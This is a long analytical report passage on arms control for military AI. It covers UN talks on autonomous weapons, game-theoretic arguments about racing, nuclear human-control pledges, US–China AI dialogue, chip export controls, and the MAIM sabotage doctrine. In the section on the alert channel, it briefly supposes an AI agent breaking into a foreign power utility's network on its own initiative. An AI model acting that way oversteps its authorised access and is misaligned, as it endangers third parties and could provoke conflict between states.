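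According to the same investigation, on the final day of the expert group's September session, American and Russian diplomats met behind closed doors for about 15 hours and removed the requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably and that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike. The Post's three sources are anonymous, but Austria complained openly at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

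Israel and India have argued mostly about scope. Bruun and colleagues report that Israel joined China, Russia and the United States in insisting on the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to delete it, in case it excluded weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. Israel at first supported a clarification meant to close that loophole. India wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, because a looser one might include guided missiles. Both had reservations about the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", partly because it was unclear whether the duty would cover design and deployment as well as use. In November 2026 Israel again opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

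Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* attributes the deadlock over definitions to countries' fear that accepting one could restrict their own forces in battle. Arguments over a single word make sense if governments expect the word to constrain them.

China sounds more favourable. In September it told the preparatory meeting that it supports continuing to develop rules within the CCW. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), citing The Guardian, lists it among the states that in November supported a new protocol or were open to one. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* reports that eighteen months earlier Amnesty International had grouped China with the United States, Russia and India as preferring national guidelines or existing law.

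China's support for limits depends on a narrow definition of the banned weapon. In a 2018 position paper and a 2022 working paper, China listed five features: the weapon is lethal, operates without human control for its whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would not cover any drone with an abort button, or the Harpy, which does not learn. A ban on these terms would barely restrict China, since hardly any army would want such a weapon.

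### Hostility as the common cause

In his 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Gray argues that states that fear each other enough to need arms limits are too hostile to agree on them, so agreement is possible only between states on good terms, which have little need for it.

The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank sceptical of arms control, restated the argument in August 2026. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) examines a century of mainly naval and nuclear agreements and concludes that negotiating alone never improved relations between enemies. In the foreword, Keith Payne, the institute's co-founder, argues like Gray that hostility eases first, then the drive for arms weakens, and only then can negotiators make progress.

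Dodge also rejects the idea that American weapons drive the build-ups of America's adversaries. She writes that these states pursue their own political goals with minimal regard for American actions, and notes that none of them copied the American halt to nuclear testing or the cuts after the Cold War. If she is right, the rivals are arming independently rather than racing. But her examples show only that adversaries did not copy American restraint, and a state that ignores its rival's cuts may still respond to its rival's new missiles.

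Gray's argument implies that states with treaties could race less often than states without them even if treaties have no effect. Suppose there are 200 pairs of states, half of them hostile and half friendly. Whether or not they have a treaty, 80% of the hostile pairs race and 20% of the friendly pairs do. Friendly pairs sign treaties far more often, so the pairs with treaties race less.

| | Hostile pairs that race | Friendly pairs that race | All pairs that race |
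|---|---|---|---|
| With a treaty | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 of 100 |
| Without a treaty | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 of 100 |

Comparing hostile pairs only with other hostile pairs removes the apparent effect of a treaty, which seems to cut the chance of a race by more than half if one looks only at the last column. Anyone who blames the current build-up on missing rules has to rule out the possibility that the conditions that produce a race also prevent a treaty.

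Some evidence suggests that politics keeps states from agreeing on military AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that, after the A Coruña summit in February 2026, several attendees said tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign the declaration. The declaration was voluntary, so its legal force can hardly have been the obstacle.

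Hostility is a weaker explanation for which governments refuse binding rules. The United States already had bad relations with China and Russia before it turned against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2025, under a new president. RBC-Ukraine also lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, although it was fighting for survival with drones. Perhaps Ukraine saw little risk in this position because it expected Russia to block the text. Even so, if hostility decided which governments refuse, we would expect Ukraine to be among them.

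Gray's paradox can also become circular. If every treaty between rivals counts as proof that their hostility had eased, no treaty could disprove the theory. To test it, researchers have to judge how hostile the two sides were without considering whether they signed a treaty.

### Who would comply

The fear of cheating is the most widespread of the three arguments, and people who want limits share it. BTW Media reports that Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the A Coruña summit as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which countries favour responsible military AI but fear falling behind adversaries that ignore the rules.

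Dodge argues that this risk falls unevenly. In her account, the United States obeys the letter of its treaties and even avoids programmes that might violate their spirit, while its adversaries ignore treaties when convenient and use them to hold back American programmes.

In the treaty game described earlier, this means that the two sides lose different amounts if they are caught cheating. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheating, so a state complies only if it would lose at least 2 by being caught. A democracy with a free press and independent courts might lose 4, so it complies. A closed autocracy might lose only 1, so it can expect 3.5 from cheating, more than the 3 it would get by complying. As long as the autocracy's cheating goes unnoticed, the democracy gets 1, less than the 2 it would have had if neither had signed.

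The result in this example depends mostly on the loss of 1. If the democracy armed as soon as it discovered the cheating, the autocracy would lose 2 and have nothing to gain by cheating. So the argument also depends on victims responding slowly. Payne says that Washington does respond slowly, because officials who have invested in an agreement are reluctant to admit that the other side is breaking it. He and Dodge propose a designated team of internal critics to guard against such mistakes in future negotiations, which suggests that even they would not rule out every treaty.

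Russia's conduct in Geneva is hard to reconcile with this argument. Russia spent a week resisting the word "negotiate", though a state that planned to cheat should have welcomed a treaty that restrained the United States, particularly one without inspectors. It may have doubted that the United States would ever join, or it may have expected a binding rule to constrain it too.

### If AI gives a lasting lead

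A government that expects to win the race has a different reason to refuse limits. At the UN in September 2026, Trump said the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). At the Security Council, the US representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said the opposing position would help certain major powers preserve their technological superiority.

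Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, explains why the lead might be large. He expects enormous drone forces, directed by AI models in large data centres, to overtake today's improvised drone warfare, much as a few giant firms took over the early internet. A military superpower would then need investment on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes. He also thinks neither Washington nor Beijing will accept limits in the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Ferguson has a financial interest in the outcome, as an investor in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups.

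A lasting lead changes the two-state game. In the original version, each state gets 2 if both arm and 3 if both hold back. Now suppose that an all-out race leaves one side permanently ahead, with 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A state that gives itself an even chance of winning still expects 2 from the race and still prefers restraint. But a state that puts its chance at 80% expects 3.2, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. Above 75%, better inspection does not help, because the state would rather race than have both sides hold back.

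Both states may refuse for this reason, even though at most one of them can be right. If each puts its own chance of winning at 80%, each expects 3.2, but evenly matched rivals would average only 2. Overconfidence can therefore block an agreement that would leave both better off.

The model predicts that the leading state opposes limits and the state that is behind asks for them. That fits the American and Chinese speeches about AI in general, but it does not fit Russia. Ferguson considers Russia the worst placed of the major powers, so by this logic it should have been the keenest to stop.

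A lead is also far from certain to last. Ferguson himself writes that China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's, and that drone designs, processors and open-source models are so widespread that many second-tier powers could acquire significant forces. If rivals can catch up within a few years, the value of racing falls back towards 2. He also leaves nuclear weapons out of his ranking of the powers, although a state that has them can still threaten an opponent whose drones are far better.

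The argument about AGI applies to only some proposals. A rule against weapons that target people would still let a government build the most capable general models it could, so a country that refused any limit on AI research might still give up anti-personnel drones.

### How enemies come to agree

The main reply to Gray is that rivals have signed arms limits while intensely hostile to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did repeatedly. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, explains how this can happen without trust. States sign agreements to gain an advantage as well as to increase stability, and each side may expect the same agreement to favour it.

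The 1972 treaty that limited missile defences shows that a country may accept arms limits even when it believes it is ahead. Pentagon leaders thought American electronics and computing would produce far better defences than the Soviets could build. But Congress looked unlikely to pay for more than two sites, so Pentagon leaders came to favour holding the Soviets to the same low level. The treaty let both sides continue research and withdraw if their supreme interests required it. By analogy, a government confident of its lead in military AI might accept limits on deployment if it could continue its research and retain a right to withdraw.

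A sceptic can answer that such a treaty merely recorded what Congress had already decided, and the article mentions critics who believe that arms control generally just ratifies the existing balance. That may be true of the American side in 1972, but it does not explain why the Pentagon wanted the treaty to bind the Soviet side too.

Rival states can also fear the same accident. Ferguson thinks broad arms control on AI between the two superpowers is highly unlikely, but accepts that they may cooperate to keep AI models from accidentally triggering a war. According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States said that human control over autonomous weapons had come up in talks between Trump and Xi Jinping at an Asia-Pacific summit, though it still declined to support a binding treaty.

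To support their conclusion, the sceptics have to show that adding a rule would leave behaviour unchanged, not just that rivalry drives states to arm. In the invented world of 200 pairs, the hostile pairs raced just as often with a treaty as without one. If a treaty instead reduced their rate from 80% to 60%, hostility would still be the main cause of racing, but racing would be more common without the treaty.

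Governments have behaved as if rules make a difference. RTVI reports that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to the September session, nearly twice as many as other countries. Sceptics of rules might reply that a law-abiding army fears being the only one to comply, but then a rule would change what at least that army does. The best evidence for the sceptics would be two hostile states that accepted a binding limit on a weapon they both wanted, then built it just as fast or spent the savings on another weapon the treaty did not cover.

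## The case for narrower limits than a general treaty

Rivals that refuse to limit weapons they expect to need may still agree to prevent an accident neither wants, such as a computer starting a nuclear war by mistake. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues think blanket bans on AI capabilities are unlikely because states want the advantage they bring. They would rather limit particular functions and behaviour. Such limits also need fewer signatures, since only nine states have nuclear weapons, while any of 128 states can block a text in Geneva.

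Four narrower measures get the most attention: pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, confidence-building measures, controls on exports of advanced chips, and the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Pledges and confidence-building measures need the rival's agreement, but a state can restrict exports or threaten sabotage without it. All four deal with racing or the risk of nuclear use, and none would do much to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons.

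### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had already committed to this in a 2022 paper for Non-Proliferation Treaty members. In October 2026 India told the UN it supports the same principle, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Russia has made no clear official pledge, but Su and colleagues quote the commander of its missile forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in this decision was "currently impractical".

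A government has a reason to keep such a pledge even if its rival cheats, because a machine that fires by mistake endangers its owner too. That makes the pledge easier to sustain than the limits in the treaty game, where each side gains by cheating. The exception is a state that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war. It may want retaliation to be automatic, so that an attacker could not prevent it by killing the leaders.

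In December 2025 the General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The UN summary of the 118 to 9 vote lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but does not include their reasons.

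The resolution's wording suggests some reasons for opposing it. Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Assembly's demand covers whole systems, including sensors and radio links. It also treats human control as a stopgap until disarmament, which the nuclear powers have no plans to carry out. France and Britain did not oppose the broader resolution on military AI at the same meeting, so they probably objected to something specific in the nuclear text. The American vote is harder to interpret because the United States opposed all three AI resolutions that day. Russia also opposed all three, and in the talks on autonomous weapons it rejects any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement". None of this shows that the four governments want machines to launch missiles.

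States without nuclear weapons have also resisted the idea. The United States wanted a sentence on human control over nuclear use in its 2023 Political Declaration, but dropped it while seeking endorsements. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states feared that it would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have asked for both a total ban on the weapons and human control over them. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. According to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes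 with Joint Declaration*, the same declaration called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy". A nuclear-armed state could hardly sign a text that says this, even if it agreed with everything in it about AI.

### Why "human control" has no agreed meaning

Software could classify a radar track as an incoming missile, estimate its target and draft three possible responses for a president to choose from. The president would make the decision, but software would have shaped everything the president knew about it. Su and colleagues find that states have not worked out which of these steps must stay under human control.

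States also differ on how much a person has to do at each step. A system with a *human in the loop* waits for a person to approve its action, while one with a *human on the loop* goes ahead unless a person stops it. Governments may use "human control" for either, though the difference could be decisive if the supervisor has ten seconds to react.

The United States has one of the stricter policies. Its 2022 nuclear policy requires a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This could cover the officer who checks a satellite warning, depending on what counts as critical. In India's nuclear command, only a political council can authorise use, and an executive council supplies it with information. A pledge about "the decision" would bind the political council, but the executive council could still give it a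 briefing written by software.

Even the phrase "nuclear command, control and communications" means different things in China and the United States, so the two governments could sign the same text and exempt different equipment. In China, according to Su and colleagues, it mainly means the software and applications of technical command systems. The American definition covers the infrastructure for watching, planning, deciding and directing forces.

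The main weakness of these pledges is therefore that almost any system complies if a person takes the final step. People who work with a reliable machine also tend to stop questioning it, a habit known as *automation bias*. A list of functions would be more useful than the general phrase. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start by telling each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising.

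The same researchers propose a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as an uncrewed submarine with a nuclear warhead. The ban might have to include any autonomous platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional arms, since a state could otherwise relabel a nuclear system as conventional. They believe nobody operates such a system yet, so the ban would be preemptive, like the one on blinding lasers. But Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, so at least one nuclear power would have to give up a weapon it is developing.

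US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If his account is correct, their agreement goes beyond nuclear weapons. China's state news agency Xinhua was less specific. In a passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control. Trump spoke of minimal safeguards but, when a reporter asked what those were, said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

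Bessent's version of the agreement would not restrict most autonomous weapons. It would require a human to be involved in major military operations, and a general who orders an offensive meets that requirement even if every drone then picks its own targets.

### Confidence-building measures and the US–China channel

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that confidence-building measures may suit the present better than arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from AI. Citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may have changed by the time diplomats finish negotiating.

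A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents at sea offers a model. It required captains to keep their distance and not to practise attacks on the other side's ships, but it did not limit the size of either navy. Su and colleagues would like similar rules of conduct for autonomous systems and for conventional weapons that use AI, especially under water, where encounters with submarines carrying nuclear missiles are most dangerous.

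Such rules would be easier to check than limits on software. If uncrewed vessels had to stay two kilometres from a crewed submarine, the submarine's crew could often tell whether one had come too close without knowing its code. However, a government that complained about its submarine being followed would also confirm where the submarine had been.

The newest measure is a channel through which the United States and China would alert each other to serious AI incidents. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel and a dialogue on what the White House calls "superintelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Their officials had discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). In November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that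 he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

If an AI agent belonging to an American company broke into a Chinese power utility's network on its own initiative, the Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the US government and prepare to respond. A prompt US warning, with enough technical detail for China to check it, could prevent that. The channel would help less with drones or targeting software, since the topics Bessent named mostly concern models and the companies that make them.

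It is unclear whether the dialogue has met as a body. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, but reports from the summit describe a conversation about AI between the two presidents, not a working session of officials. The governments also have not said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

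A communication channel also works only if the other side answers, and governments are most tempted to refuse contact during a crisis, when they need it most. China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

### Export controls on chips

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced chips to China, and it can tighten or loosen these controls without negotiating with anyone.

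Chinese companies got around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this. According to the Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that would give companies from China, or from some twenty other restricted countries, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the department sees a higher risk of smuggling, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

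The case for the controls is that they preserve a lead. The H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence in November 2026, and Bessent thought China's own chipmakers were "probably many years behind". A lead could also make the race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the model of competing AI teams discussed earlier, widening the leader's margin from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster between bitter rivals from 90% to 50%. But the model holds each team's capability fixed, so it leaves out anything the trailing team does to catch up.

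Critics of the controls worry about that. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to their efforts to build a domestic supply. If those efforts succeed, the controls will have helped create a competitor that Washington cannot cut off. China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Beijing had a strong countermeasure available because its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month.

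Retaliation over minerals is a trade conflict, though, whereas an arms race requires a military build-up in response. China's investment in chips is closer to such a build-up, but Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the 2022 controls. There is also little evidence that the controls hurt diplomacy, since Trump and Xi talked about safeguards on AI three days after the new rule came out.

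Effective chip controls could also weaken the American interest in limits while giving China more reason to ask for them. In the two-state game, when the prize was a lasting lead, a state preferred racing to mutual restraint once it put its chance of winning above 75%. If chip controls raised that estimate from 70% to 80%, the state would no longer want an agreement.

The main weakness of the controls for military AI is that they don't cover most of the weapons. The V-Bat drone's computer has a small fraction of the performance that the controls are meant to restrict. The controls mainly affect the large models used for intelligence analysis, planning and decision support, and even there they are difficult to enforce. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted advanced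 Nvidia chips to China.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to restrain a rival. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

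Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the possibility that one state could build AI far more capable than anyone else's. That state might then be able to disarm its rivals, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everybody. Rivals that expected either outcome would rather stop the project than wait. They could begin with spying, move to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They want to make it more stable, for example by clarifying the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities.

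Fujimoto and Benz list MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. That stretches the meaning of "arms control", since MAIM relies on threats and can operate without any agreement.

The threat would not have to be certain to work. Suppose again that a successful bid for lasting dominance is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, and that a state whose bid fails to sabotage ends up with 1. If rivals stop a bid with probability d, bidding is worth

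4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d,

which is no better than restraint once d reaches one third.

Detection is harder than the comparison with nuclear weapons implies. Retaliation can deter a nuclear strike even though it comes afterwards, because the attacker expects it, but sabotage has to happen before a rival's bid for a decisive military system succeeds. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is serving chatbot users or training such a system. If the breakthrough comes from a better algorithm instead of a bigger building, there may be little to detect.

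There is also no agreed definition of a bid for dominance. Suppose one large AI project in ten is such a bid, and a rival's spies recognise 80% of the real bids but wrongly flag 20% of the ordinary projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag 8 real bids and 18 ordinary ones, so more than two thirds of the sabotage would hit ordinary projects. A stricter test would spare more ordinary projects but miss more real bids. Defenders of MAIM can answer that a vague threshold makes governments cautious, but it may also make them expect an attack whatever they do.

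Then there is escalation. A state that lets its rival win gets 0 in this game. If it sabotages the bid successfully and the rival does not retaliate, the two are back in an ordinary race worth 2. If the sabotage starts a war that costs it 10, then with a probability of war w, sabotage is worth

2(1 − w) − 10w = 2 − 12w.

The threat is therefore credible only if the risk of war is below one in six. If the war would be nuclear and the loss is set at 100, the limit falls to about 2%. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would surely carry more risk than that, so only the lower steps on the ladder look credible between nuclear powers.

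Covert cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but a victim that mistakes the damage for an ordinary software fault will not be deterred from bidding for dominance and will start again. If the victim knows who attacked it, the risk of retaliation returns. A government that expects such attacks can also disperse or bury its data centres, which makes its intentions harder to read, or threaten nuclear retaliation to protect them.

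## How military AI has spread without binding rules

If a lack of rules drives the spread of military AI, states under looser rules should adopt it sooner and in riskier forms, and new norms should slow adoption. If rivalry between states drives the spread, adoption should follow wars, threats and defence budgets, regardless of which agreements a government has signed.

The first prediction is hard to test because no treaty on military AI binds any state. Since the lack of a treaty is the same for every state, it cannot explain why Ukraine adopted the technology faster than Brazil, though it could still raise adoption everywhere. Weaker constraints, such as national policies, UN arms embargoes and the conditions companies attach to their products, do vary between states.

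### Autonomous weapons in combat

The largest documented use of AI in weapons is in the war in Ukraine. Pilots still steer most drones there through a video link. Jamming often cuts that link in the last few hundred metres, so manufacturers on both sides have added *terminal guidance*. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and image-recognition software flies the drone into it even if the signal drops. Because a person has selected the target, a drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon as defined earlier.

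Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that terminal guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need only one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. But by her count Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, when it made nearly two million drones in total.

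Claims of full autonomy have come from people with a reason to exaggerate. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker, which was selling the Scout drone, told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that the V2U, a drone used by its enemy Russia, could search for and choose targets by itself. Recovered electronics may show that a drone can recognise targets, but not whether anyone approved a particular strike. Anews makes the same point about public information in general.

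An older case from Libya is just as unclear. In 2021 the UN panel monitoring the country's arms embargo reported that forces allied with the government had used Turkish Kargu-2 munitions against retreating fighters. The panel said the munitions were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that they had chosen their own targets in that battle, and the manufacturer says an operator must approve each attack.

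In Sudan's civil war, which began in 2023, drones have spread to a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces. The army it is fighting flies Iranian and Turkish models. The group has used Chinese-made drones to strike cities far behind the front, including Port Sudan in May 2025. Investigators have linked its weapons to the United Arab Emirates, which denies supplying them. Public accounts describe drones that people fly remotely or send to fixed coordinates, and do not establish that AI chose any target. Sudan is therefore weak evidence about military AI, although commentators often cite it as a warning.

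### Software that proposes targets

Decision-support systems have spread further than autonomous weapons, and their existence is better documented. The dispute over them is mostly about how carefully people check the software's recommendations.

In Gaza, Israel has used a system called Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and one called Lavender, which flags people as possible targets. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a study group at Harvard, describes both as tools for high-precision targeting that draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. But six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* in April 2024 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, that about one in ten of them was marked wrongly, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving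 a strike. If the first two figures are right, the software wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. Neither side disputes that people authorised the strikes, but if the officers' account is accurate, that authorisation was close to a formality.

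The United States used similar software in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The main US platform for organising intelligence is the Maven Smart System, run by the software company Palantir. Former defence officials and contractors told the BBC that the language model Claude was part of Maven and supported operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić*, which relays the same interviews, reports that analysts used Maven to go through satellite and drone images, and that Claude and other models then helped identify potential targets and draft one-page reports for superiors.

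These accounts come largely from unnamed people, although The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a separate Washington Post report from March that Claude was supporting the bombing campaign. None of the accounts describes a model ordering a strike. They also don't say how often officers rejected targets the software proposed, which would be the most useful thing to know about human control. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) attributes to Al Jazeera a further claim that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The report does not say what the model did there.

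China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its systems have no comparable combat record. The Belfer Center's study group dates the official goal of "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technologies throughout the armed forces, to 2020. The group also reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. In September 2025 Beijing paraded uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones, but the parade did not show how much they can do without an operator.

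### Budgets, exports and adopters

Global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and is forecast to reach $38.8 billion in 2028, according to an estimate cited by the Belfer Center. The forecast implies growth of about 33% a year from 2023. AI accounted for less than 0.4% of the roughly $2.4 trillion the world spent on its armed forces in 2023.

Budgets since then are hard to compare with this estimate. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them a separate budget line. That is more than the supposed world total for AI three years earlier, probably because the request covers whole aircraft and boats as well as their software. It was a little over 1% of a total defence request of about $1 trillion. China does not publish an equivalent figure, so outsiders cannot say with confidence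 which country spends more.

Exports of military AI are also hard to measure, because arms trade statistics do not separate drones and missiles that use AI from those that do not. The Turkish company Baykar reported exports of about $1.8 billion for 2024, and more than thirty countries have bought its TB2 drone. Those sales show how fast armed drones have spread, but they are a poor measure of the spread of AI because crews fly the TB2 remotely.

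There is no authoritative count of states that use military AI, and any count would depend mostly on the definition. Nearly every large army is an adopter if logistics software qualifies, but the documented list is much shorter if only weapons that choose their own targets do. Some of the adoptions on that shorter list are old. Israel, for example, sold the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, to China, India, South Korea, Turkey and Chile, in most cases more than twenty years ago. A jump in the number of adopters may therefore mean only that the count has begun to include software that armies already had.

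### Cheap parts and slow armies

A small drone that can carry an explosive costs a few hundred dollars in Ukraine, and the computer that lets it recognise a tank can cost little more. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson module in Russia's V2U drone. Nvidia sells Jetson computers to robot builders and hobbyists, and the entry-level kit cost $249 at the end of 2024. China's DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through intermediaries.

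Software can be even cheaper. Anyone can download an openly released model, retrain it on military images or documents and run it without the developer's knowledge. In 2024 researchers linked to China's armed forces described an intelligence tool they had built on Llama, which Meta had released under a licence forbidding military use. States that cannot afford to train a large model can also license one, which the Belfer Center's study group considers a real opportunity for smaller economies.

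Armed groups can buy and download the same technology. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. According to Anews, the UN human rights office shares the ICRC's fear that, without a ban, such groups could get autonomous weapons too. They clearly have drones, but so far there is little evidence that they let AI choose the targets.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a military innovation spreads slowly when it costs a lot or requires armed forces to reorganise. AI-guided drones have become cheap, but to use them well an army has to train operators, supply batteries, update software every few weeks and persuade officers to change how they fight.

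Data is another bottleneck. By late 2024 one Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of drone video, which developers can use to train models. Peacetime armies have no comparable data, and a model trained on footage of Ukrainian fields may fail over a jungle or at sea. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in *International Security* in 2022 that AI performs best where data is plentiful and people agree on what they want from it, and that both conditions are often missing in war.

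Even the United States, the biggest military spender, has struggled to field autonomous systems in large numbers. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of them within two years. Press reports at the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. No treaty restricted the programme, and it cost little by Pentagon standards. Procurement problems, immature technology and the difficulty of making different manufacturers' drones work together seem to have caused the delay.

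### When a supplier sets the limits

A company can refuse to sell to an army, or sell only on conditions, without an agreement among 128 states in Geneva. Google, Meta and OpenAI once banned military use of their models, but according to the Belfer Center's study group they have since lifted those bans. The most serious test of such limits came in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude.

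The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

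Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement of 26 February, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, that such weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today". He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making them more reliable. So he left open allowing this use once the technology improved, a weaker position than that of campaigners who want a ban on weapons that target people.

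The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in how it used AI. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

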